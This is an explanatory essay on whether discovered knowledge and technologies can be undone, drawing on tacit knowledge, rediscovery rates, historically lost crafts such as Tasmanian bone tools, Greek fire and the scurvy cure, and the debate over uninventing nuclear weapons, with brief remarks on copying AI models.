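# Why discovered knowledge and invented technologies cannot be uninvented

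## What does it mean to say that an invention cannot be undone?

To say that an invention cannot be undone, or "uninvented", means that once people have learned how to make something, destroying it does not erase that knowledge. The saying is most familiar from debates about nuclear weapons. People now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where a trained model is a computer file that its holders can copy.

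Destroying an object does not destroy the knowledge of how to make it. If a flood carries off a town's only bridge, the engineers who know how to build bridges are still alive and their textbooks still exist, so the town can build another once it finds the money. Bridges would disappear for good only if such engineers and textbooks were lost everywhere.

### Four things that undoing could mean

People use "undoing" for at least four different acts, and the acts are not equally hard.

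The most complete way to undo an invention is to forget it, so that nobody alive knows how to make it and no surviving record would let anyone learn. A society can forget an invention through neglect. It is harder to see how anyone could order a society to forget, because whoever enforced the order would need to know what everyone else was supposed to forget.

A car maker can recall a faulty model because each car is a single object with a registered owner, who no longer has the car after returning it. But someone who returns a document or a file can keep a copy. Knowledge can therefore be recalled only while its owner can count the copies and check on every holder.

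Dismantling a technology removes the means of producing it, such as factories, special materials and trained teams. South Africa took its nuclear weapons apart in the early 1990s, but Carrigan (2007) points out in *Learning to build the bomb* that its nuclear energy and enrichment programmes continued at the core of its economy.

People can stop using a technology without losing the knowledge or the factories behind it. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion essay from Common Dreams, bases its argument on this. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to dig seaports by melting Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs, and Freeman Dyson spent years on a rocket that would be propelled by a string of nuclear explosions. Both ideas were dropped without being forgotten. They were easy to give up because nobody stood to gain much by persisting, whereas a technology that still gives its owner an advantage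 over a rival is harder to abandon.

The saying that an invention cannot be undone is well supported if "undone" means forgotten, at least as something a government could bring about on purpose. It is nearly as well supported if "undone" means recalled, once copies have reached people whom the owner cannot identify. It is false if "undone" means dismantled or no longer used, since both happen all the time. So even if we cannot forget how to make something, it does not follow that we will always have it. The claim about forgetting also has critics. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could lose the practical skills needed to build nuclear weapons.

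### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Carrigan quotes the definitions from a 1995 academic article by Spinardi and Mackenzie. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". It consists of skill and judgement, which people acquire by practice or from someone who already has them. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, and Collins (2001) lists laser-building, nuclear weapons, biological procedures and veterinary surgery among the fields where later researchers found tacit knowledge.

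The classic study is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one working early in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and announced it in January 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for items that any laser laboratory would already own. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

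Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of information he traced involved someone going to work at the source laboratory for a time. He also heard of two cases in which people had tried to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts had failed.

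Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge. University groups saw one another as competitors, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but never the whole truth. In other cases the experts did not realise what they knew. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which a British group found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding lost the first group perhaps six months and £2,000. Another group built what it took to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up without finding out why.

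Collins's study is small, and he chose a new experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. He also left open the possibility that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading anything. Some unwritten knowledge can also be written down. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and even manufacturers' part numbers. But when an American laboratory set out to follow it, the first thing the staff did was telephone the authors.

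Carrigan gives a more recent example, from Iran's centrifuge programme. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but a significant number of their centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. They found by trial and error that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a machine that spins at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The Iranians lost perhaps a few weeks, which suggests that a determined group can replace missing tacit knowledge, though doing so takes time.

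Explicit knowledge of an invention lasts because anyone can copy it, but tacit knowledge lasts only while practitioners train successors. People may therefore be unable to reproduce a technology even when the archives hold a complete written record of it.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays

The simplest reason is that knowledge is easy to copy, and copying it leaves the original in place. If a thief photographs the drawings for a machine instead of taking the machine, the owner still has both, and a second set of drawings now exists. Every reader of a paper can likewise pass on what it contains. This is fully true only of explicit knowledge. A skilled laser-builder can also teach the skill without losing it, but only to a few people at a time and over weeks or months.

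A second reason is that if the knowledge did vanish, someone else might find it again. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, as Brian Potter recounts in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). Some entries on the list are looser matches than these, such as Kant's sketch of how the solar system formed and Laplace's much more detailed account forty years later.

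The usual explanation is that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. The telegraph needed electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, all of which were available to anyone interested by the 1830s. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Two years earlier he had gone further, calling all scientific discoveries "in principle multiples" (quoted in a blog essay on his work, *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples is close to a natural test of what happens when knowledge is lost. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Similarly, Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity was in print but had little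 influence until three botanists arrived at the same results in 1900.

Lists like these prove that rediscovery happens, but they cannot show how often, because nobody compiles a matching list of things that only one person found. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews attempts to measure the rate, which turns out to be low for ordinary work. A 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists implies that a researcher had about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing any given project to a competitor. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared databank before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. American patent records give a far lower figure, about 0.02 per cent.

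Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen to a result that its author abandoned. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it is still unfound after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Important ideas are more likely to be found because more people are looking for them. With a 10 per cent yearly chance, only 12 per cent would remain unfound after twenty years. Nobody has measured that 10 per cent figure, but there is good evidence that the chance is higher for important ideas. In the databank, the most sought-after group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. The history of the Cold War is also consistent with these estimates. When American mathematicians gained freer access to Soviet work around 1990, they found decades of results that no one in the West had reproduced. The Harvard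 mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years.

A much larger study seems to contradict this. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) concludes that breakthroughs do come in multiples. Li and colleagues searched the citations of more than 40 million journal articles for papers that displaced the work they built on, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing its predecessor. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries, as with Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who each recast Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. But they looked only at influential papers, where Clancy would expect to find multiples, and two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result. They also found that a few discoveries have many independent finders, producing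 a longer tail than Merton's mathematical model implied. His model predicted that the number of co-discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, as it would if every discovery had the same modest chance of a duplicate. So if a field's knowledge were lost, people would probably rediscover its central ideas but few of its details.

Merton warned that if the number of scientists working on a problem falls far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. People who quote him tend to leave this condition out. Nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a discovery likely, because historians see those who solved a problem and seldom those who worked on it and failed.

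The remaining reason is that other people learn from a success that the goal can be reached. An announcement is enough to give them this proof of possibility, even if the method stays secret. The Canadians had built their laser despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. Most British scientists learned that it did from a short note in *New Scientist*, which was no help in building one. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Even so, eighteen months after that first news, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were trying to. They learned the method through contact with successful builders, but the news gave them a reason to seek that contact. Before January 1970, a group whose laser would not fire had to wonder whether such a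 laser was possible. Afterwards, the group knew that the fault was its own and could keep looking for it. Of everything an inventor knows, this is probably the hardest to keep secret, since any open use of the invention reveals it. AI developers reveal it whenever they demonstrate a new capability.

### The arithmetic of erasure

Suppose the holders of a file agree, or are ordered, to delete it. There are *n* holders, and each deletes their copy with probability *p*, independently of the others. The file is completely erased only if every holder deletes it, so the probability of complete erasure is *p*ⁿ.

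| Chance that each holder deletes | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each holder of a file independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it, the chance that every copy is erased is about 37 per cent with 100 holders and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000. For even odds of erasure with 1,000 holders, each holder's chance of failing to delete the file would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,400. A single surviving copy is enough to undo the work, because its holder can make a thousand more.

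The formula assumes that holders act independently, but real holders often do not. All the copies may be on one company's servers, or in one city when it burns. Suppose a deletion campaign has a 50 per cent chance of reaching every holder and a 50 per cent chance of reaching only 98 per cent of them. Average compliance is still 99 per cent, but the chance of erasing all 1,000 copies is now about 50 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent. A large number of copies is therefore weak protection if one event can reach them all.

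If holders decide independently, by contrast, any variation in their willingness to delete makes total erasure less likely than the average suggests. Suppose 999 people are certain to delete their copies and one is certain to refuse. Average compliance is 99.9 per cent, for which the table gives a 37 per cent chance of success, but the true chance is zero. The formula also treats *n* as fixed and known, but an order to delete something draws attention to it, and some people will make new copies as a result.

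### Reconstitution time

In practice, the important measure is reconstitution time, which is how long a given actor would need to regain a capability after dismantling or forgetting it. Erasing every copy of a design would still leave people who remember how the invention worked, and a country might be unable to build it even with every copy intact.

The time needed to build a TEA laser varied widely among builders with much the same explicit knowledge. According to Collins, anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days, and the more complex version might take several weeks. A laboratory new to the work needed repeated contact with an experienced one, and a single piece of misleading advice could delay it by half a year. As far as Collins could discover, no laboratory had ever succeeded using only the published papers.

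Uninvention is the far end of the scale, a loss so complete that regaining the technology would mean inventing it again. We can roughly estimate how long that would take from Clancy's rates. At a constant 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance of rediscovery reaches one half after 23 to 34 years, and at 10 per cent a year, after a little under seven. Those figures are for a result that nobody knows is possible. People who remember that a lost technology once worked know that it is possible, so they should usually rediscover it sooner.

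Irreversibility becomes a matter of degree when it is measured in time, and nuclear scholars have begun to treat it that way. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, proposes maximising the irreversibility of disarmament by "unmaking" the whole complex behind the weapons, including its materials, competencies and institutions, the meanings people attach to it, and the tacit knowledge it sustains. The longer the reconstitution time, the more thoroughly a state has undone the invention for its own purposes, even if the written knowledge survives. An analyst named Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warns that a former weapons state might find it "terribly hard" to relearn bomb design after a long absence. But reconstitution time depends on the actor. A state with retired weapons designers and a working reactor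 needs less time than a state with neither, and the same ban may add ten years for one but only a few months for the other.

Reversibility also matters in debates about AI policy. As AI systems take over more of the world's work and decisions, some people argue for keeping humans in control because, if that turns out to be a mistake, people can hand over power later, whereas they may be unable to take it back. This applies the general reversibility argument, that under uncertainty we should prefer actions we can undo, because keeping a choice open has value (option value) until we know more. The triviality objection is that every action is irreversible in some respect, if only because the time spent on it cannot be recovered, so requiring reversibility would forbid either everything or nothing. Since no one can take back some knowledge, the reversibility argument may matter most there, or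 may be pointless.

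## Have technologies ever been lost?

Communities have lost technologies several times, but people elsewhere usually kept using them. Scholars have argued most about Tasmania, where useful tools seem to have disappeared for thousands of years without anyone intending it.

### The tools that disappeared from Tasmania

People were living in Tasmania by 41,600 years ago, according to Archaeology Magazine's *First People Arrived in Tasmania 41,000 Years Ago* (2024). They walked there over land that then joined the island to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea flooded this land bridge and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. After that, the Tasmanians had no known contact with anyone else until European explorers began to arrive in the eighteenth century.

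The Europeans who reached Tasmania met people who used about 24 kinds of tool. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes how Aboriginal groups across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. The mainlanders may have invented some of those tools after the sea rose, so this gap does not prove that the Tasmanians lost anything. Bone tools are better evidence of loss. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers about 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old, and none in layers younger than about 3,500 years.

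Fish bones also disappear from the record. They are plentiful in layers from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago but absent across the island after about 3,800 years ago. The islanders refused fish with disgust when Europeans offered it. The archaeologist Bassett doubts that the Tasmanians ever fished and suggests that the bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich answers that the later layers contain seal bones but no fish bones. He also infers that the islanders lost the ability to make warm clothing, because some of the missing bone tools were probably used to sew skins, though no one has found the clothes.

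Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools improved. They became smaller and finer, and their makers fetched stone from further away. A general decline in ability would not explain this, so Henrich looked for a process that could make some skills worse while others improved.

### How a small population can lose a skill

Henrich's explanation is a mathematical model of people learning from one another. Suppose that *N* people can make nets, and that every learner in the next generation copies the best of them. A typical learner ends up less skilled than the teacher by an amount α. Learners make different mistakes and different lucky guesses, and β measures how widely their results spread. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of learners who do much better than the rest, including a few who surpass the teacher.

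Copying the best person gives learners a head start over copying an average one. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people will be about β ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Against this, learners lose skill in the copying. The few very good learners pull the average result above the typical one by βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577, so the average loss is α − βε. Subtracting the loss from the head start gives the change in average skill per generation, Δz̄:

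Δz̄ = β ln *N* − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

If the result is positive, the skill improves from one generation to the next. If it is negative, the skill decays. Setting it to zero gives the critical population, *N\**, which is the smallest pool of learners that can keep the skill going:

*N\** = exp(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. To avoid decay, a skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 616 learners, and one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670. Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older adults, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and arrives at 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. With that many learners, the skill with a ratio of 7 would slowly improve and the skill with a ratio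 of 8 would slowly decay. Before the sea rose, when Tasmanians could also learn from people in southern Australia, both skills could have improved.

The model also suggests why lost skills might stay lost. A clever Tasmanian could have reinvented a difficult tool at any time, but with too few people learning to make it, later generations would have made worse versions and eventually stopped making it. Rediscovery therefore restores a technology only if enough people learn it.

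### Objections to the model

Dwight Read, also an anthropologist, rejected both the model and the idea that the Tasmanians had suffered a harmful loss. Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that their tools were sufficient for the tasks they faced. Skills take time to learn, and people may abandon one when they change how they get their food. Read also thought the model needed implausible values of α and β, an objection that Read and Andersson repeated in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, accepted for publication in 2018.

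Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, defended the values with an example. A grandmaster who scores 150 on an archery test trains 1,000 novices, who typically score about 30. The gap of 120 points (α) and a spread of 20 (β) give a ratio α/β of 6. By the formula, the best novice should score about 180, so the next class will have a better teacher. In a class of ten, the best novice should score only about 88. The example makes a ratio of 6 believable, but it does not measure any real craft.

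Read claimed that the tools were adequate, but Henrich replied that people in similar or harsher places had far more equipment. The Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, hunted seals as the Tasmanians did, but also had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Henrich then compared foraging peoples by counting the parts in their most complex tool of each of four types. Tasmania scored 7, against about 27 predicted from its climate. The Tiwi, who live on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 against a predicted 14.6. The Andaman Islanders scored well above their prediction, which is a problem for a theory about isolation. Henrich suggested that they had been in touch with Asia, but the evidence for this was a few mentions by early travellers and writers.

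Ten years later, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the fullest attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They objected to the assumption that learners copy the best person available, because children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had already considered a mixture, in which a fraction *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. The rate of change is then *p* times as large, and the critical population stays the same. But this version assumes that children copy their parents without loss. If children also lose skill when copying parents, the craft needs more learners to survive.

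In an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Vaesen accepted that assuming learners copy the best teacher is cautious when explaining a loss, because worse teachers would make decay more likely. They would, but they would also weaken the connection between decay and population size. If everyone copied only a parent, the number of learners would make no difference. Vaesen also found that the model's result largely holds if skill follows a normal distribution, though the population must then fall further to produce the same loss.

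The evidence from real societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Only two linked larger populations to more complex culture. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of the negative studies had used census figures instead of the number of people who share information, including those in neighbouring groups. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reported a paper-plane contest in which the smaller groups made the greatest improvements in flight distance. A later modelling study, *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, supports Henrich's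 point that census figures are a poor measure, especially where many people copy a few. It also notes that there is no established way to estimate effective population size, which leaves the theory hard to test.

The strongest objection to the model's account of Tasmania is that the bone tools were easy to make. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and the maker simply broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough stone. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made bark canoes, all of which are harder. If so, this contradicts the model, which predicts that the hardest skills will be lost first. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming.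 Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this one case.

We can be fairly sure that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and did not resume for more than three thousand years. The explanation that their population was too small is much less certain. Humanity as a whole did not lose the technology, since people on the mainland made bone tools throughout that time.

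### Canoes, Greek fire and Roman concrete

It is harder to argue that some islanders in Oceania had no use for the technology they lost. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Torres Islanders, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo rafts. The rafts were useless for fishing and could not leave the island group, so the islanders' ancestors must have arrived in something better. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the skill of canoe-making, but those on the largest island had begun to recover it by the mid-nineteenth century. Henrich, who retells both cases, says the new canoes were still cruder than the old ones. Wood was available in both places, but people had lost the skill to make canoes from it, and regaining even part of that skill was slow.

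Greek fire was a Byzantine weapon that sprayed burning liquid at enemy ships. The Byzantines used it from about 673 until at least the 1180s, according to *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* (Charles, 2026), and no one has recovered the recipe. Secrecy protected the weapon but made the knowledge easier to lose. World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire* says that only a select few knew the formula, which emperors handed down to their successors. Even the makers may not have known the whole process. A podcast script, Everything Everywhere's *The Secret of Greek Fire*, says that the state divided the knowledge among different people. It adds that Bulgars captured a spraying device and some of the liquid in 812 but could not make them work, and that Arabs who captured a fireship in 827 could not copy the recipe.

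Greek fire may have been lost for reasons other than a forgotten recipe. In 2002 a team led by the Byzantine historian John Haldon tried to reproduce the weapon and settled on a light crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian. Open Forum's *The mystery of Greek fire* gives two possible reasons for the weapon's decline. The Byzantines may have forgotten how the spraying device worked, or they may have lost control of the oil. If they lost the oil, they could have known the recipe and still been unable to use it. The exact technology remains lost, but this matters only to historians today because twentieth-century armies had flamethrowers and napalm, which surpassed what it did.

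Roman marine concrete fell out of use even though its recipe survived. Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash from around the Bay of Naples and set it under water to make harbour walls, some of which are still standing. The architect Vitruvius recorded the ingredients and proportions in the first century BC, and monks copied his book through the Middle Ages. But after the western empire fell, hardly anyone was building harbours on that scale, and the trade that had shipped Naples ash around the Mediterranean shrank. Builders in some places kept using volcanic mortars. The English engineer John Smeaton used Italian ash in the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, and in the next century builders gained a stronger, faster-setting material in Portland cement.

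Roman concrete is still better than modern concrete in one respect, its durability in seawater, where concrete reinforced with steel can decay within decades. In 2017 the geologist Marie Jackson and colleagues reported that seawater seeping through the Roman material had caused interlocking crystals to grow inside it. Modern researchers have recovered the material and also learned why harbour walls made of it hardened with age, which the Romans could see but had no means of explaining.

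### The cure that stopped working

The British navy forgot how to prevent scurvy even though the remedy was in print, thousands of people knew about it and the navy badly wanted it. Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed many sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six treatments to six pairs of sick sailors, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. From 1795 the navy issued lemon juice widely, and scurvy nearly disappeared from its ships.

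In the 1860s the navy changed from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and long storage and contact with copper pipes destroyed much of what there was. Nobody had reason to think the change mattered, because acid was thought to prevent scurvy and limes are at least as acidic as lemons. The mistake went unnoticed for a while because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then the disease struck the British Arctic expedition of 1875, which carried lime juice. Many doctors concluded that citrus had never been the real cure and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Scott's men suffered from scurvy in the Antarctic as late as 1902.

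Scientists recovered the cure for scurvy partly by luck. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, while studying a different disease, happened to produce scurvy in guinea pigs, among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C. Other scientists could then use guinea pigs to test quickly which foods prevented scurvy. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London showed that lime juice was far weaker than lemon juice, and by 1932 chemists had identified the vitamin.

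This loss lasted about half a century. The navy had kept the written rule but did not understand it well enough to notice when a substitution had broken it. Making more copies of Lind's book would not have helped. But the book and the lemons still existed, so once scientists had a good test, they could correct the mistake within a few years.

### Japan did not forget the gun

In some famous cases of lost technology, people only used the technology less. The best-known case is Japan's supposed retreat from firearms. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then turned back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control, and the samurai disliked a weapon that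 let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Perrin offered this as proof that a society can choose to give up an advanced weapon, and his argument interested campaigners for nuclear disarmament.

Historians of Japan have corrected much of this account. The shoguns and regional lords kept guns in their arsenals, samurai went on studying gunnery, and government armies used firearms against the Shimabara rebels in 1637 and 1638. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside where guns were common and farmers treated them as tools for scaring animals away from crops. The peace after 1638 explains the decline of military gunmaking better than a dislike of guns does. Japanese weapons did fall behind those of Europe, but the country caught up quickly. Around 1850, before the American fleet arrived to demand trade, engineers in the domain of Saga followed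 a Dutch handbook to build a furnace for casting iron cannon, and succeeded after several failures.

So Japan had not lost the gun in any sense that would make it hard to recover. It still had smiths, working weapons and access to foreign books, and its reconstitution time, even for modern artillery, was a matter of years. If the peace had also emptied the workshops and cut off access to foreign books, the decline in gun use could have become a real loss.

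### What real losses have in common

Few people knew how to make Greek fire, and they kept it secret. The canoe-makers of the Torres Islands had no written instructions to leave behind. In such cases, a craft can be lost when a small group dies or disperses. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a modelling study, argues that dividing a population into specialised guilds may let it keep more skills while making each one easier to lose.

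The loss of a technology often starts with weak demand. When people stop buying something, its makers stop training apprentices, and their tacit knowledge dies with them. American weapons makers had this problem with Fogbank, a secret warhead material that they struggled to make again after production stopped. People also forget skills they don't practice. *Use it or lose it* (2025) describes a computer model of Neanderthals who relied on wildfires to light their campfires. In the model, groups lost the practice more often than they kept it.

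Most of these conditions do not apply to knowledge that people around the world store on computers and want to use. Many people have copies of a popular program or an open-weight AI model, it needs no secrecy, and copying loses nothing. In Henrich's terms, α and β are both zero for a perfect copy, so having few holders does not make a file decay. Digital storage alone still does not make knowledge safe. NASA erased and reused its original data tapes of the first Moon landing when there were few copies and little demand for them. A file is also useless without software and machines that can read it.

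The developers of closed AI models keep their weights and many of their training methods secret, so only a few companies have that knowledge, much as only a few Byzantines knew how to make Greek fire. But demand for AI is far greater, and many rivals are working on the same problems, so rediscovery is likely. The ability to make the hardware is easier to lose, because the most advanced chips take skills that only a few firms have and that their staff learn largely on the job. If those firms closed and their engineers scattered, people could still have every AI model on disk, but fewer and fewer machines could run the largest ones as the old chips wore out.

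## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Defenders of nuclear weapons often argue that abolishing them would be futile because people would still know how to build them. They say that if every country disarmed, one could secretly rebuild and threaten the rest, so the present nuclear powers are safer keeping their weapons. As prime minister in the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher used this argument to defend Britain's weapons. A group of prominent American defence scholars, quoted by MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*, likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. Ward Wilson, an American who campaigns for abolition, admits that the argument "has won debates for 50 years". Even some abolitionists share its premise. Jonathan Schell, who wrote *The Abolition* (1984), held that nobody could erase the knowledge from the world, as Foreign Policy In Focus notes.

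The argument also assumes that a country with the surviving knowledge could turn it into a bomb fairly quickly. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, set out to test that assumption.

### What the designers could not write down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that bomb designers' tacit knowledge would die with them if they trained no successors, and that whoever inherited their textbooks, diagrams and computer programs would have to work out the rest again. They suggested that after a gap of about two generations in design and production, building a bomb might be closer to reinventing it than to copying it.

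Their evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which built the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists had worked out the idea of the bomb in some detail, and several of them expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the weapon would be easy once someone else had produced the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000.

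Most of the unexpected work was engineering. The staff had to shape metals that nobody had worked before, make explosives to a precision that no earlier use had required, and invent instruments to find out whether it was all working. The laboratory even hired an entomologist, because biologists were used to handling very small samples. This work shows that making a bomb took more than nuclear physics, but the additional knowledge was not necessarily tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that some of it may have been ordinary engineering knowledge that a metallurgist could have looked up.

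They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly American. By the late 1980s these laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some of them a million lines long. The designers insisted that the programs were only approximations, and that knowing when to trust them took experience of real tests. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the size of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years of working beside older colleagues to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States then had about fifty good designers and had never had more than about eighty. One of them had tried to put everything a designer knew into a secret textbook but could not do it.

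The factories relied on the same people. When a component was nicked or scratched, the factory asked the laboratory whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, answered 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each type of weapon.

The designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and said they had acquired that judgement through testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that the few designers who favoured a ban said the same thing about judgement, and that the laboratories' computer specialists, who had good reason to defend the programs, did not claim that the programs were sufficient. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error, and a simple, heavy bomb may need much less judgement.

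### Copies that took longer than the original

According to the dates MacKenzie and Spinardi collected, none of the countries that started later developed nuclear weapons faster. They should have if written instructions were enough.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None; it was the first |
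| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little from its Soviet advisers |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet programme is the closest thing to a test of how far explicit knowledge goes on its own. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of a British team, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the bomb that later destroyed Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided to copy it because that seemed safer than using a Soviet design. The project had Stalin's full support and some of the best physicists in Europe, but it still took four years. Officials questioned Khariton's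 request for 70 people to staff the design centre, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The stolen description still saved effort, because the Soviets could concentrate on one approach, whereas the Americans had pursued several at once.

Britain had Fuchs himself, along with other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They had been made to leave their records behind, so they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. In 1944 the British had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The veterans could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them, since no one in the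 group had seen every part of the work. They also failed to produce a copy, because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb and made changes that led to a different design. Some of the delay had nothing to do with knowledge, because Britain was short of money and other government departments would not release skilled staff.

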